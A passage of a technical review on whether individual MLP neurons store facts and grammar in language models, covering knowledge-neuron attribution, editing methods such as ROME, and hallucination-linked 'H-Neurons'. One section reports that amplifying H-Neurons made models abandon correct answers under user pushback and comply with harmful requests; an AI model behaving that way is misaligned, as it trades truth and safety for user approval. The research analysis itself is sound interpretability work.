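| Model | Grammar | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 (0.55–0.67) | 0.52 (0.21–0.87) |
| GPT-2 | 0.18 (0.15–0.24) | 0.55 (0.27–0.76) |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.36 (0.24–0.48) | 0.46 (0.16–0.80) |

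Grammar and facts are similar in BERT, the model that Niu and colleagues discuss in their main text, but in GPT-2 every factual relation has a higher score than every type of grammatical sentence. With the initial 70% cutoff, the search found between 1.5 and 42 neurons per fact in GPT-2, depending on the relation, but only 0.06 to 1.3 for grammar.

However, R² measures how consistently a prediction depends on the same neurons across prompts, not how few neurons it depends on. If a prediction depended a little on each of 10,000 neurons, in the same proportions on every prompt, R² would be 1. A high R² therefore can't show that a few neurons are responsible.

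The appendix also seems to contain a sorting error. For BERT and GPT-2, the relations and the neuron counts are both in alphabetical order, so 10.462 comes right after 1.512, and 2.008 comes after 16.992. The counts probably no longer match their relations. This doesn't affect the averages and ranges above, but it makes the figures for individual relations unreliable.

#### The missing overlap test

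Niu and colleagues don't report whether any neuron was selected for both a fact and a grammatical pattern. In the one small check that the published examples allow, neither of the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected for Ireland's capital is one of BERT's two number neurons.

Even two facts with different relations share almost no neurons, so finding that a fact and a grammatical pattern share just as few wouldn't show that the model treats grammar differently from facts. A larger check would be more informative if it suppressed the neurons selected for grammatical number while BERT completes "The capital of Ireland is ___", suppressed those selected for the Dublin fact while BERT chooses between "this" and "these", and compared both effects with those of suppressing random neurons.

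Niu and colleagues claim that the same kind of component, working in the same way, handles both facts and grammar, but their argument doesn't depend on the two sharing neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found neurons for both with one method. About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, and small sets of neurons handled the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital.

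### Evidence from larger models

Two 2026 studies looked at how language models divide up their work, one within grammar and the other between grammar and reasoning.

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP. For each pattern, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Their main results concern units of the residual stream, the vector that each block adds to and passes on, rather than MLP neurons.

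Unlike Niu and colleagues, they included a random control and tested on new sentences. They used half of the sentence pairs to select units, set those units to zero, and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed random units.

Much of the difference between selected and random units comes from two models, Gemma and Mistral, where accuracy fell by 20.91 and 12.72 points. In the other five, it fell by an average of only 3.9 points. The drop in DeepSeek was 0.76 points, less than the average for random units across all models. The evidence that selected units matter more than random ones is clear in some models but weak in others.

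The study also found that different kinds of agreement share units. Patterns of agreement between nouns and words such as "this" shared 69% of their selected units on average. The figure was 40% for subject-verb agreement, but only 2% for patterns involving quantifiers. The overlap reached 86% between sentences that test the noun and sentences that test the word before it, although BERT's lists of number neurons for these two cases were very different.

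Differences in method probably explain at least part of this contrast. Dai and colleagues' method selects neurons that make one particular missing word more likely, so it tends to find neurons tied to types of words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared complete sentences, so their method can pick up a general response to broken agreement. A model could easily have both kinds of unit, and a study using only one method would miss one of them.

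#### Grammar and reasoning

Han and colleagues compared MLP neurons using 46 tasks from four domains: language (including grammar), formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The table shows the average drop in accuracy for each domain when they disabled a task's top 0.1% of neurons in models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
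|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language neurons were the most specific. When Han and colleagues disabled them, the models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as well as before. When they disabled the neurons for physical reasoning, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

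Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but most were different for each domain. This undermines the inference from shared layers to a shared mechanism. Tasks in different domains shared 3.0% of their selected neurons, compared with 12.9% for tasks in the same domain. But two random sets of this size would share about 0.1% at most, so some neurons are useful across domains.

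None of the four domains is factual recall. Physical reasoning comes closest, because it requires knowledge such as whether a calm lake or a plowed field reflects more sunlight. Han and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Hanna and colleagues, that included knowledge retrieval and found some separation of grammar and word meaning from reasoning and knowledge.

Part of the separation may also come from the selection method. Han and colleagues compared each prompt with a near-identical one with a different answer, and scored neurons by how much their activation changed between the two. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts scores zero, even if it contributes a lot to both answers. Dai and colleagues' method would give such a neuron a high score, so it should find more neurons that serve several purposes.

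### Does each neuron have one main job?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that individual neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had believed. If neurons rarely combine unrelated jobs, one neuron is unlikely to handle both Ireland's capital and plural nouns. But a neuron's one job could still be to make a certain word more likely.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studied neurons in Qwen3-32B. In recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. When it is negative, the neuron adds the reverse of its usual vector to the output. Cammarata counts the positive and negative directions, or "poles", separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

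The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", and considers this a single job that expanded. Someone else could reasonably count two or three. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on such choices and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

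The share also seems to be lower in older models. Cammarata found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons had one main meaning, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Most research on knowledge neurons started with models of that generation or earlier, so the 90% figure may be too high for them.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) provides more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. It grouped each neuron's effects into roles, based on which other parts of the network the neuron works with. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some had several unrelated roles.

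#### A neuron for "John"

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

One of their examples, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt asks about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. The neuron seems to mix religion with computer security if judged only by the texts that activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

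An attribution method could select this neuron for either fact, and the neuron would probably change the prediction more than random neurons do. But it can't be where the model stores who wrote the Gospel, because it does the same thing when the question is about software. This behavior fits both Niu and colleagues' token patterns and Ariyama's "word neurons".

Not all neurons involved in facts are like this one. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the idea that a model combines neurons for the parts of a fact.

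Larger models also use more neurons for each prediction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in prediction error to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Niu and colleagues saw a similar trend, in that suppressing grammar neurons had less effect in Llama-2-7B than in the smaller models.

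## Can a wrong or outdated fact be repaired by editing its neurons?

Editing the few neurons selected for a fact sometimes repairs it but more often fails. In tests on two models larger than BERT, the knowledge-neuron edit of Dai and colleagues produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. Other methods succeed almost every time, but in one experiment an optimized edit often worked just as well at random places in the model. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the edited neurons stored the fact.

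A model may still name Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the answer should be Dodoma. A repair must have three properties, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) call reliability, generalization and locality in *Editing Large Language Models*. Reliability is the share of edits after which the model's top answer to the prompt used for the edit is the new one, here Dodoma. Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts. Locality is the share of unrelated prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Kenya, on which the edited model answers as it did before.

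Beating random neurons in a suppression test establishes none of the three. A 29% fall in the answer's probability, the average that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT, can leave "Dar es Salaam" as the model's top answer. A much larger fall might only move a third city to the top, since suppression doesn't favor Dodoma over any other city. A fall on one wording is also weak evidence of a fall on another. And selected neurons can beat random ones while damaging other outputs, as they did in Chang and colleagues' erasure test.

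### How often does the top answer change?

Yao and colleagues edited facts from two datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, in T5-XL (3 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). For each fact, CounterFact supplies a false new answer that a model is unlikely to give before editing. They edited one fact at a time and restored the original model before the next edit.

| Edit | Model | Dataset | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
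|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | T5-XL | ZsRE | 22.5% | 22.7% | 16.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | GPT-J | ZsRE | 11.3% | 9.4% | 90.0% |
| Knowledge neurons | T5-XL | CounterFact | 47.9% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1.7% | 1.4% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-J | CounterFact | 99.9% | 97.5% | 1.0% |
| ROME | GPT-J | CounterFact | 99.8% | 86.6% | 93.6% |

Niu and colleagues consider the reliability figures they quote for knowledge neurons too low to support the knowledge neuron thesis. Dai and colleagues reported 34.4% for BERT, which is in the same range, against 0.0% for random neurons.

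An edit that does nothing scores 100% on locality, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, so a high score doesn't show that an edit worked. On ZsRE, the knowledge-neuron edit left 90% of GPT-J's unrelated answers unchanged. In T5-XL, it changed about 84% of the unrelated answers and produced the intended new answer less than a quarter of the time. On CounterFact, fine-tuning, which continues training on the new fact, almost always installed the new answer in GPT-J but also changed 99% of the unrelated answers.

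ROME did well on all three measures. Both ROME and the knowledge-neuron edit change value vectors in MLP blocks, but ROME changes the whole matrix of them in one layer, while the knowledge-neuron edit changes only a few vectors. ROME also calculates the change for each fact, whereas Dai and colleagues apply one fixed formula. Editing MLP weights can therefore reliably give a model a new answer, and the poor results for knowledge neurons probably come from the small number of neurons, the formula or both. The formula uses word embeddings, which BERT also uses to score possible answers. GPT-J scores answers with a separate set of vectors, so the formula may work poorly on it.

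Neuron-level editing can be reliable with a different method. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports success rates of 99.7% to 100% for its edits, with locality scores of 92% to 94%. But the edits scored only about 50% to 60% on carrying the change over to related questions.

That last test matters for a repair because changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also place his student years in Boston instead of Dublin. After ROME edits, GPT-J got such one-step inferences right about 51% of the time, according to Yao and colleagues. Niu and colleagues added two tests. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, then reversed the question. The model continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and it still associated Ottawa with Canada. In another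 example, they changed the person who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

The toothache example is more convincing than the one about Canada's capital, because "Italy" is a true continuation whether or not Rome is also Canada's capital, so it doesn't contradict the edit. Niu and colleagues also tested larger sets of facts and found that ROME's symmetry and synonym scores were much lower than its reliability, which was above 96%. They conclude that ROME changes associations between particular words. A fair benchmark would also measure how often the unedited model answers consistently in both directions, since we can hardly expect an edit to do better than ordinary training.

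All these figures describe single edits, but someone maintaining a model would want to correct many facts. In Yao and colleagues' tests, ROME maintained its performance for about 10 consecutive edits, but its performance had declined by the 100th. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on tasks other than factual recall, such as dialogue and natural language inference, as the number of edits grew. It included the knowledge-neuron method and found that editing harms general abilities.

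### Does the new answer hold under rewording?

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues tested whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. Dai and colleagues had kept only neurons that most wordings share, so their procedure hid any disagreement. Chen and colleagues selected neurons for each wording separately and calculated a score for each fact:

consistency = (neurons selected for more than one wording) / (neurons selected for at least one wording)

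Suppose three wordings of a fact yield the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, b, f}. Two of the six distinct neurons, a and b, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score that counts only neurons in every set would be 1/6, because only a is in all three. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version to reduce the effect of small selection errors, and called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1.

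By this measure, 77% of facts in Llama-3-8B were inconsistent under all three selection methods tested, compared with 55% in Llama-2-7B and 42% in GPT-2. Under Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B had an average score of 0.03, so almost none of their neurons recurred.

The three methods agree, but they are all versions of integrated gradients and may share its weaknesses. If many neurons contribute about equally to an answer, small differences between prompts can determine which ones pass the threshold. The score would then be low even if the model used nearly the same neurons for every prompt.

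Editing is a second way to test the selected neurons. Chen and colleagues erased facts by setting these neurons' weights to zero, then asked the original question, its paraphrases and some unrelated questions. The table shows the results for the inconsistent facts in Llama-3-8B.

| Neurons erased | Fact gone in the original wording | Fact gone in other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
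|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Selected for any wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Selected by consistency-weighted score | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

After Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of a question, the model still answered 96% of the paraphrases correctly, and it answered the original question correctly about two times in three. Erasure worked better on paraphrases for facts that counted as consistent, but it still removed only 30% of the correct answers.

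Rewording is a problem partly because editing a neuron has no effect on prompts that leave it inactive. Chen and colleagues found that the attention module influences which neurons become active. When they suppressed the strongest attention scores, the activation of a prompt's knowledge neurons fell sharply, while that of random neurons barely changed.

Erasing the neurons for every wording removed the fact from 40% of the paraphrases. But it changed a larger share of the unrelated answers, 50%, and more than doubled perplexity on ordinary text. (Locality, the share of unrelated answers left unchanged, fell to 0.50 from a starting value given as 0.80 in the paper's text but 0.90 in its table.)

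This makes the improvement on paraphrases hard to interpret. Erasure counts as successful whenever the model gives a wrong answer, so a model that could no longer answer anything would score 100%. Chen and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they measured changes in probability, but in their editing experiments they compared only different sets of selected neurons. Erasing a random set of the same size would have shown how much of the 40% comes from general damage.

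Writing in a new answer, which is closer to a repair, led to a similar trade-off. Editing the neurons for one wording produced the new answer for 8% of the paraphrases. Editing the neurons for all wordings raised this to 33% but also increased perplexity by 93%. In one example, Chen and colleagues tried to change a German politician's position from mayor to general. After they edited the neurons for all wordings, the model described him as an inspector general, a chief inspector of naval operations and a mayor of two cities.

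#### A better selection

The consistency-weighted method in the table's last row is Chen and colleagues' proposed solution. For each neuron, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its attribution scores across a fact's wordings:

weighted score = 0.7μ − 0.3σ

Suppose one neuron scores 0.9 on the first wording and zero on two others, while a second neuron scores 0.3 on all three. Both have a mean of 0.3, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.42 and a weighted score of 0.08. The second neuron's weighted score is 0.21, so the method ranks it higher.

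This selection achieved most of the gain on paraphrases with much less damage. Its average across the three editing measures was 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the neurons of one wording and 0.42 for the neurons of all wordings. The gain was smaller for new answers, where the average was 0.46, compared with 0.41 and 0.43.

However, better selection did not improve reliability. On the original wording, erasure still worked only 34% of the time, and the new answer still appeared only 29% of the time. After 100 consecutive edits, the weighted method generalized to 41% of paraphrases, compared with 8% for neurons selected from one wording, but it left only 39% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 48%.

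Translation is a bigger change of wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for neurons shared by the English and Chinese versions of a fact, so that one edit could correct a fact such as Tanzania's capital in both languages. They measured how much suppressing and amplifying the neurons changed the probability of the target fact relative to an unrelated one, and added the two ratios. In multilingual BERT, the total for the Chinese data was 7.2 with the shared neurons and 2.3 with neurons selected in English. For the English data, it was 2.4 with the shared neurons and 2.1 with neurons selected in Chinese. Editing each language's neurons in turn did better on the English data, at 3.8. These ratios don't show whether the model's top answer changed in either language.

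### Backup neurons

An edit can also fail to remove a fact because other neurons are enough to produce the answer. The same 2023 paper calls groups of such interchangeable neurons "degenerate knowledge neurons", after a term in biology for different parts that can do the same job. Suppose the method selects ten neurons for a fact. Suppressing neurons 1 and 2 hardly changes the answer's probability, and neither does suppressing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. In the formal definition, suppressing any part of the combined group must lower the answer's probability by no more than a small threshold, and suppressing the whole group must lower it by more than a large one.

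Checking every subset of ten neurons would take about 1,000 tests, and the number doubles with each additional neuron. Chen and colleagues therefore looked only for pairs of neurons that back each other up. They first suppressed each neuron alone and kept those that made little difference, then suppressed the kept neurons two at a time. They found such pairs in multilingual models and in the English-language versions of BERT and GPT-2, so the backups aren't just copies of the same fact in different languages.

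*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, allowed groups of any size and formed them from neurons strongly connected to one another. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's groups lowered the probability of the answer by 9.3% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. With the earlier pair method, suppressing all the groups in the same model lowered it by only 0.9%. The evidence from this comparison therefore comes from the larger groups.

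Chen and colleagues kept only the groups that gave the answer a high enough probability on their own, so part of the result follows from this selection. They compared their grouping with other clustering methods but not with random divisions of the same neurons.

The pattern can also occur without separate copies of a fact. In the earlier two-neuron example, suppressing either neuron had far less effect than suppressing both because the probability was already close to its maximum. A large surplus of evidence for "Dodoma", spread over many neurons, would produce the same pattern as a set of backup copies.

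A repair has to deal with whatever still supports the old answer. If several groups of neurons can each produce that answer, suppressing one group may barely change the prediction, and an editor may wrongly conclude that those neurons have no connection to the fact. A random-neuron control may not catch this mistake, because as long as the other groups are active, suppressing that one may have no more effect than suppressing random neurons. Suppressing every group would avoid this problem, but it would damage any other facts those neurons contribute to.

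### What does a successful edit prove?

Even when an edit meets all three requirements, we can conclude that the edited neurons stored the fact only if the edit would have failed elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this assumption in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and found a case where it's false.

They edited attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, rather than MLP neurons. They wanted Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

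For the first edit, Wang and Veitch calculated the average difference between each selected head's outputs on truthful and false answers, and added a multiple of that difference while the model ran. They repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads produced much better answers than editing random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

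Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with an optimized one. They trained a small change, restricted to the chosen heads, to make truthful answers more likely than false ones. At the selected heads, this worked about as well as training a similar change across all the attention modules, which they treat as the best achievable result. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads where the simple edit had failed. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the best result, and none of those five was among the heads where the classifier was especially accurate.

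The selected heads looked special because the selection and the simple edit relied on the same measurements. The simple edit works badly on heads where truthful and false answers are hard to tell apart, because those heads give a noisy estimate of the difference between the two kinds of answer. Attribution scores and the suppression test for knowledge neurons overlap in a similar way.

The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Most knowledge-neuron studies also measure probabilities, so selected neurons could have a real advantage over random ones on that measure without being a better place to change what the model writes.

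The result doesn't transfer directly to knowledge neurons. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and Wang and Veitch trained their edits on 6,560 pairs of answers rather than a single fact. Their edits were also only partly local, since each one acted through a single head but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The strength of an edit to an MLP neuron's value vector depends only on that neuron's activation, so an optimizer has far less information to use.

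#### Editing facts in the "wrong" layer

Two years earlier, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had found a similar mismatch for facts, although they studied whole MLP layers rather than neurons. They located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its internal states.
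2. Add noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Run the noisy prompt again, put the saved states back in a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the original probability returns.

Hase and colleagues found that edits were not reliably more successful in layers with larger tracing effects, although they should be if tracing finds where a model keeps a fact. They used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, and measured how far that answer's probability rose as a share of the maximum possible increase. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, larger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers, the correlation was close to zero.

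Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Someone who always edited at a good layer would therefore gain almost nothing from knowing where tracing had located a particular fact.

ROME's success rate averaged above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

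They suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since each block adds to a shared stream of information. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to put it in some of them. They cite the suppression and amplification tests of Dai and colleagues as an example of using edits to confirm where a fact is stored. They argue that such tests don't show whether the same change could be made elsewhere in the network.

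Causal tracing could be wrong about where facts are stored, and a better method might predict which edits succeed. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) avoided this uncertainty by injecting synthetic facts into known parts of Qwen2.5-7B and then trying to make the model unlearn them. Its localization method identified the right storage site in 17 of 18 pairs. Yet the storage site was a poor guide to where to intervene. It matched the better place for only 17 of 36 facts, about what would be expected by chance. For 35 of the 36, changing a small add-on module (LoRA) worked better than changing the model's original weights.

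#### Would a better explanation help?

Hase and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of how models work "may not always translate to insights" about changing their behavior. Niu and colleagues share their doubts about causal tracing but disagree with this conclusion. They think current explanations are too narrow, and that researchers should study the whole circuit behind an answer, including the attention modules, and stop describing it with metaphors about knowledge. They expect this fuller account to give better control over a model.

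The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Hase and colleagues also think interpretability will probably improve editing at some point. The consistency-weighted selection somewhat supports Niu and colleagues, since it was based on a finding about how neurons respond to different wordings and led to less damaging edits. But Niu and colleagues don't demonstrate a circuit-based edit that outperforms ROME, so their prediction remains unconfirmed.

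### The control a repair claim needs

To show that a repair worked *because* it targeted the right neurons, researchers need to compare it with the same optimized edit at random neurons, using the same training examples, number of adjustable weights and amount of optimization. The updating test of Dai and colleagues doesn't meet this standard, because it shows only that their fixed formula failed at random neurons, not that every edit would.

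*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) comes closer. It trained the parts of a model that several localization methods had selected, and compared them with random parts containing the same number of parameters. It also compared them with random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model.

A control for neuron edits should measure side effects as carefully as success. Suppose an edit adds a vector d to a neuron's value vector. If the neuron's activation is m on the target prompt and m′ on an unrelated one, the edit changes the MLP block's output by m × d on the first prompt and m′ × d on the second. The side effect is therefore m′/m times the intended effect, whatever d the optimizer produces. The next table shows two imaginary neurons whose edits must each add 4 units in the direction of "Dodoma".

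| Edited neuron | Activation on the target prompt | Activation on an unrelated prompt | Size of d | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mainly on this fact | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Nearly inactive on this fact | 0.05 | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |

Both edits are equally reliable on the target prompt, but the second would probably make the unrelated answer wrong. If an experiment measured only reliability, editing a random neuron could seem to work as well as editing a selected one.

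When an edit changes several neurons, the optimizer can make their side effects cancel out. With four neurons in one layer, it can usually install the new answer and cancel the side effects in that direction on three other prompts. With 1,000 neurons, it can do this for up to 999 other prompts. Location should therefore matter more when editing four neurons than when editing a large set, and the control must use as many random neurons as selected ones.

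The calculation also shows that a neuron is a good place to edit if it is active on prompts about Tanzania's capital and mostly inactive on others, even if the model didn't store the old fact there. A second control should edit neurons that have this activation pattern but low attribution scores. If those edits work just as well, the attribution method is no more useful for choosing where to edit than a search for neurons with this pattern.

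Even if editing the selected neurons worked clearly better than both controls, this would show only that they are a good place to edit. To test whether they store the fact, researchers need to know in advance where the fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method to define the correct location would be circular, because the test would then measure only agreement with that method. *LACUNA* instead sets the storage location before the model is trained on the data.

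The optimized control is practical for a sample of facts. Nineteen random draws per fact are the fewest that allow a p-value of 0.05 for the average effect, so a test on 100 facts would require 1,900 additional edits. The experimenter should compare the selected and random neurons on prompts not used in the edit, and report reliability, generalization and locality separately for each group.

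## Does suppressing neurons linked to hallucination correct false answers?

Tests with random-neuron controls suggest that suppressing neurons linked to hallucination doesn't correct false answers. In the most direct test, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that suppression made two models slightly less accurate (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). The neurons do help predict which answers are false, but large enough sets of random neurons often predict this nearly as well.

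A hallucination is a fluent, confident answer that is false. Correcting one by editing requires knowing the correct fact and changing the model's weights. Suppressing hallucination neurons would require neither, because it would reduce the activity of the same few neurons on every question while the model runs. Dai and colleagues looked for neurons that make one particular answer more likely, whereas hallucination researchers look for neurons whose activity predicts that an answer will be false, whatever the question.

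### How H-Neurons were found

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its block's output while the model produced the words of the answer. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v:

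contribution = (|m| × length of v) / (length of the block's output vector)

A classifier was trained on these contributions to distinguish false answers from both true answers and the surrounding words. A penalty pushed most of its weights to zero, and the neurons that kept positive weights were named "H-Neurons". They made up 0.002% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (about 9) and 0.035% in Mistral-7B (about 160).

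On new TriviaQA questions, classifiers using H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. But on questions about things that don't exist, the classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons scored 43.1% and the one using random neurons scored 50.6%, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons did better in every setting.

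The contribution formula measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction. A neuron with a large contribution may push the model toward the false answer, away from it, or neither, so selecting neurons this way doesn't show what suppressing them will do.

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-Neurons, the neurons linked to hallucination, by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that H-Neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. They describe no random-neuron control for this experiment, so other neurons with large contributions might have had the same effect.

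They also don't report whether suppression turned false answers into correct ones. TriviaQA would have been a poor test of this, because they chose the classifier's penalty partly by how well the models did on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed. In their discussion, they call simple suppression or amplification "insufficient for effective control".

### What suppression did to accuracy

Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in two Google models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. Of the 348,160 MLP neurons in each model, they tested 9 H-Neurons in Gemma on TriviaQA and 7 in MedGemma on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They multiplied the neurons' activations by 0, 1 or 2 and measured accuracy on 500 questions per condition, with five random seeds. The control used an equal number of random neurons from the same layers.

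| Model and questions | Intact | H-Neurons suppressed | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. If these neurons had been causing the false answers, accuracy should have gone up. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy in both models, so suppression looks more like a general disturbance than the removal of a cause of errors. Cavus and colleagues didn't test whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they name this as the most important follow-up.

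They conclude that H-Neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce, but the table supports this only weakly. Suppressing random neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of suppressing H-Neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from suppressing H-Neurons. The reported p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) come from comparing the model with H-Neurons suppressed to the intact model, not to the random control, and they report no range for the random results.

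A net fall in accuracy can also hide some corrections. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only the answers that changed. With b correct answers lost and c false answers corrected, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the test for MedGemma pooled all 2,500 answers from the five seeds, the 0.9-point fall in accuracy means that suppression made about 22 more answers false than it corrected. A p-value of 0.026 corresponds to a χ² of about 5, which implies that about 100 answers changed between correct and false. Suppression would then have corrected roughly 40 false answers (about 3% of them) and made roughly 60 correct answers false (about 5%). Some of these answers may have changed by chance.

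Accuracy also doesn't measure one possible benefit. If H-Neurons do promote over-compliance, suppressing them might lead a model to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing something. Most users would prefer that, but Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as incorrect, so replacing a false answer with a refusal wouldn't raise accuracy.

#### A second test, in six domains

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured the rate of false answers in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 held-out questions from each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. Setting the H-Neurons to zero raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points, or about 7 answers in 3,600 (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Random neurons had almost no effect at any scale.

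Their detection results cast further doubt on turning down the same neurons for every question. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one; guessing gives 0.5. Across five models, AUROC averaged 0.783 when the test questions came from the domain used to select the neurons and 0.563 when they came from another.

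Some detectors worked in reverse. In one model, a detector trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so activity that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers about morality. Even if suppressing those neurons reduced errors in one domain, it might increase them in the other.

Detectors seem to transfer better between similar kinds of question. In Cavus and colleagues' study, a detector trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, and both datasets consist of open-ended factual questions.

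### Random neurons also predict false answers

Suppressing nine neurons may do little because many others carry the same information. The prediction tests in *NeuroActiSep* support this explanation. They used activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Small sets of selected neurons gave better predictions than random sets on TriviaQA, but not always on TruthfulQA.

Selection stopped helping with larger sets of neurons. *NeuroActiSep* used thousands of neurons per model, and on the dataset used for selection, the selected neurons had AUROCs of 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 in Mistral, Qwen and Llama. Sets drawn at random from the whole model did slightly better, at 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768. The lowest-ranked neurons performed close to chance, so the information is widespread but not present in every neuron.

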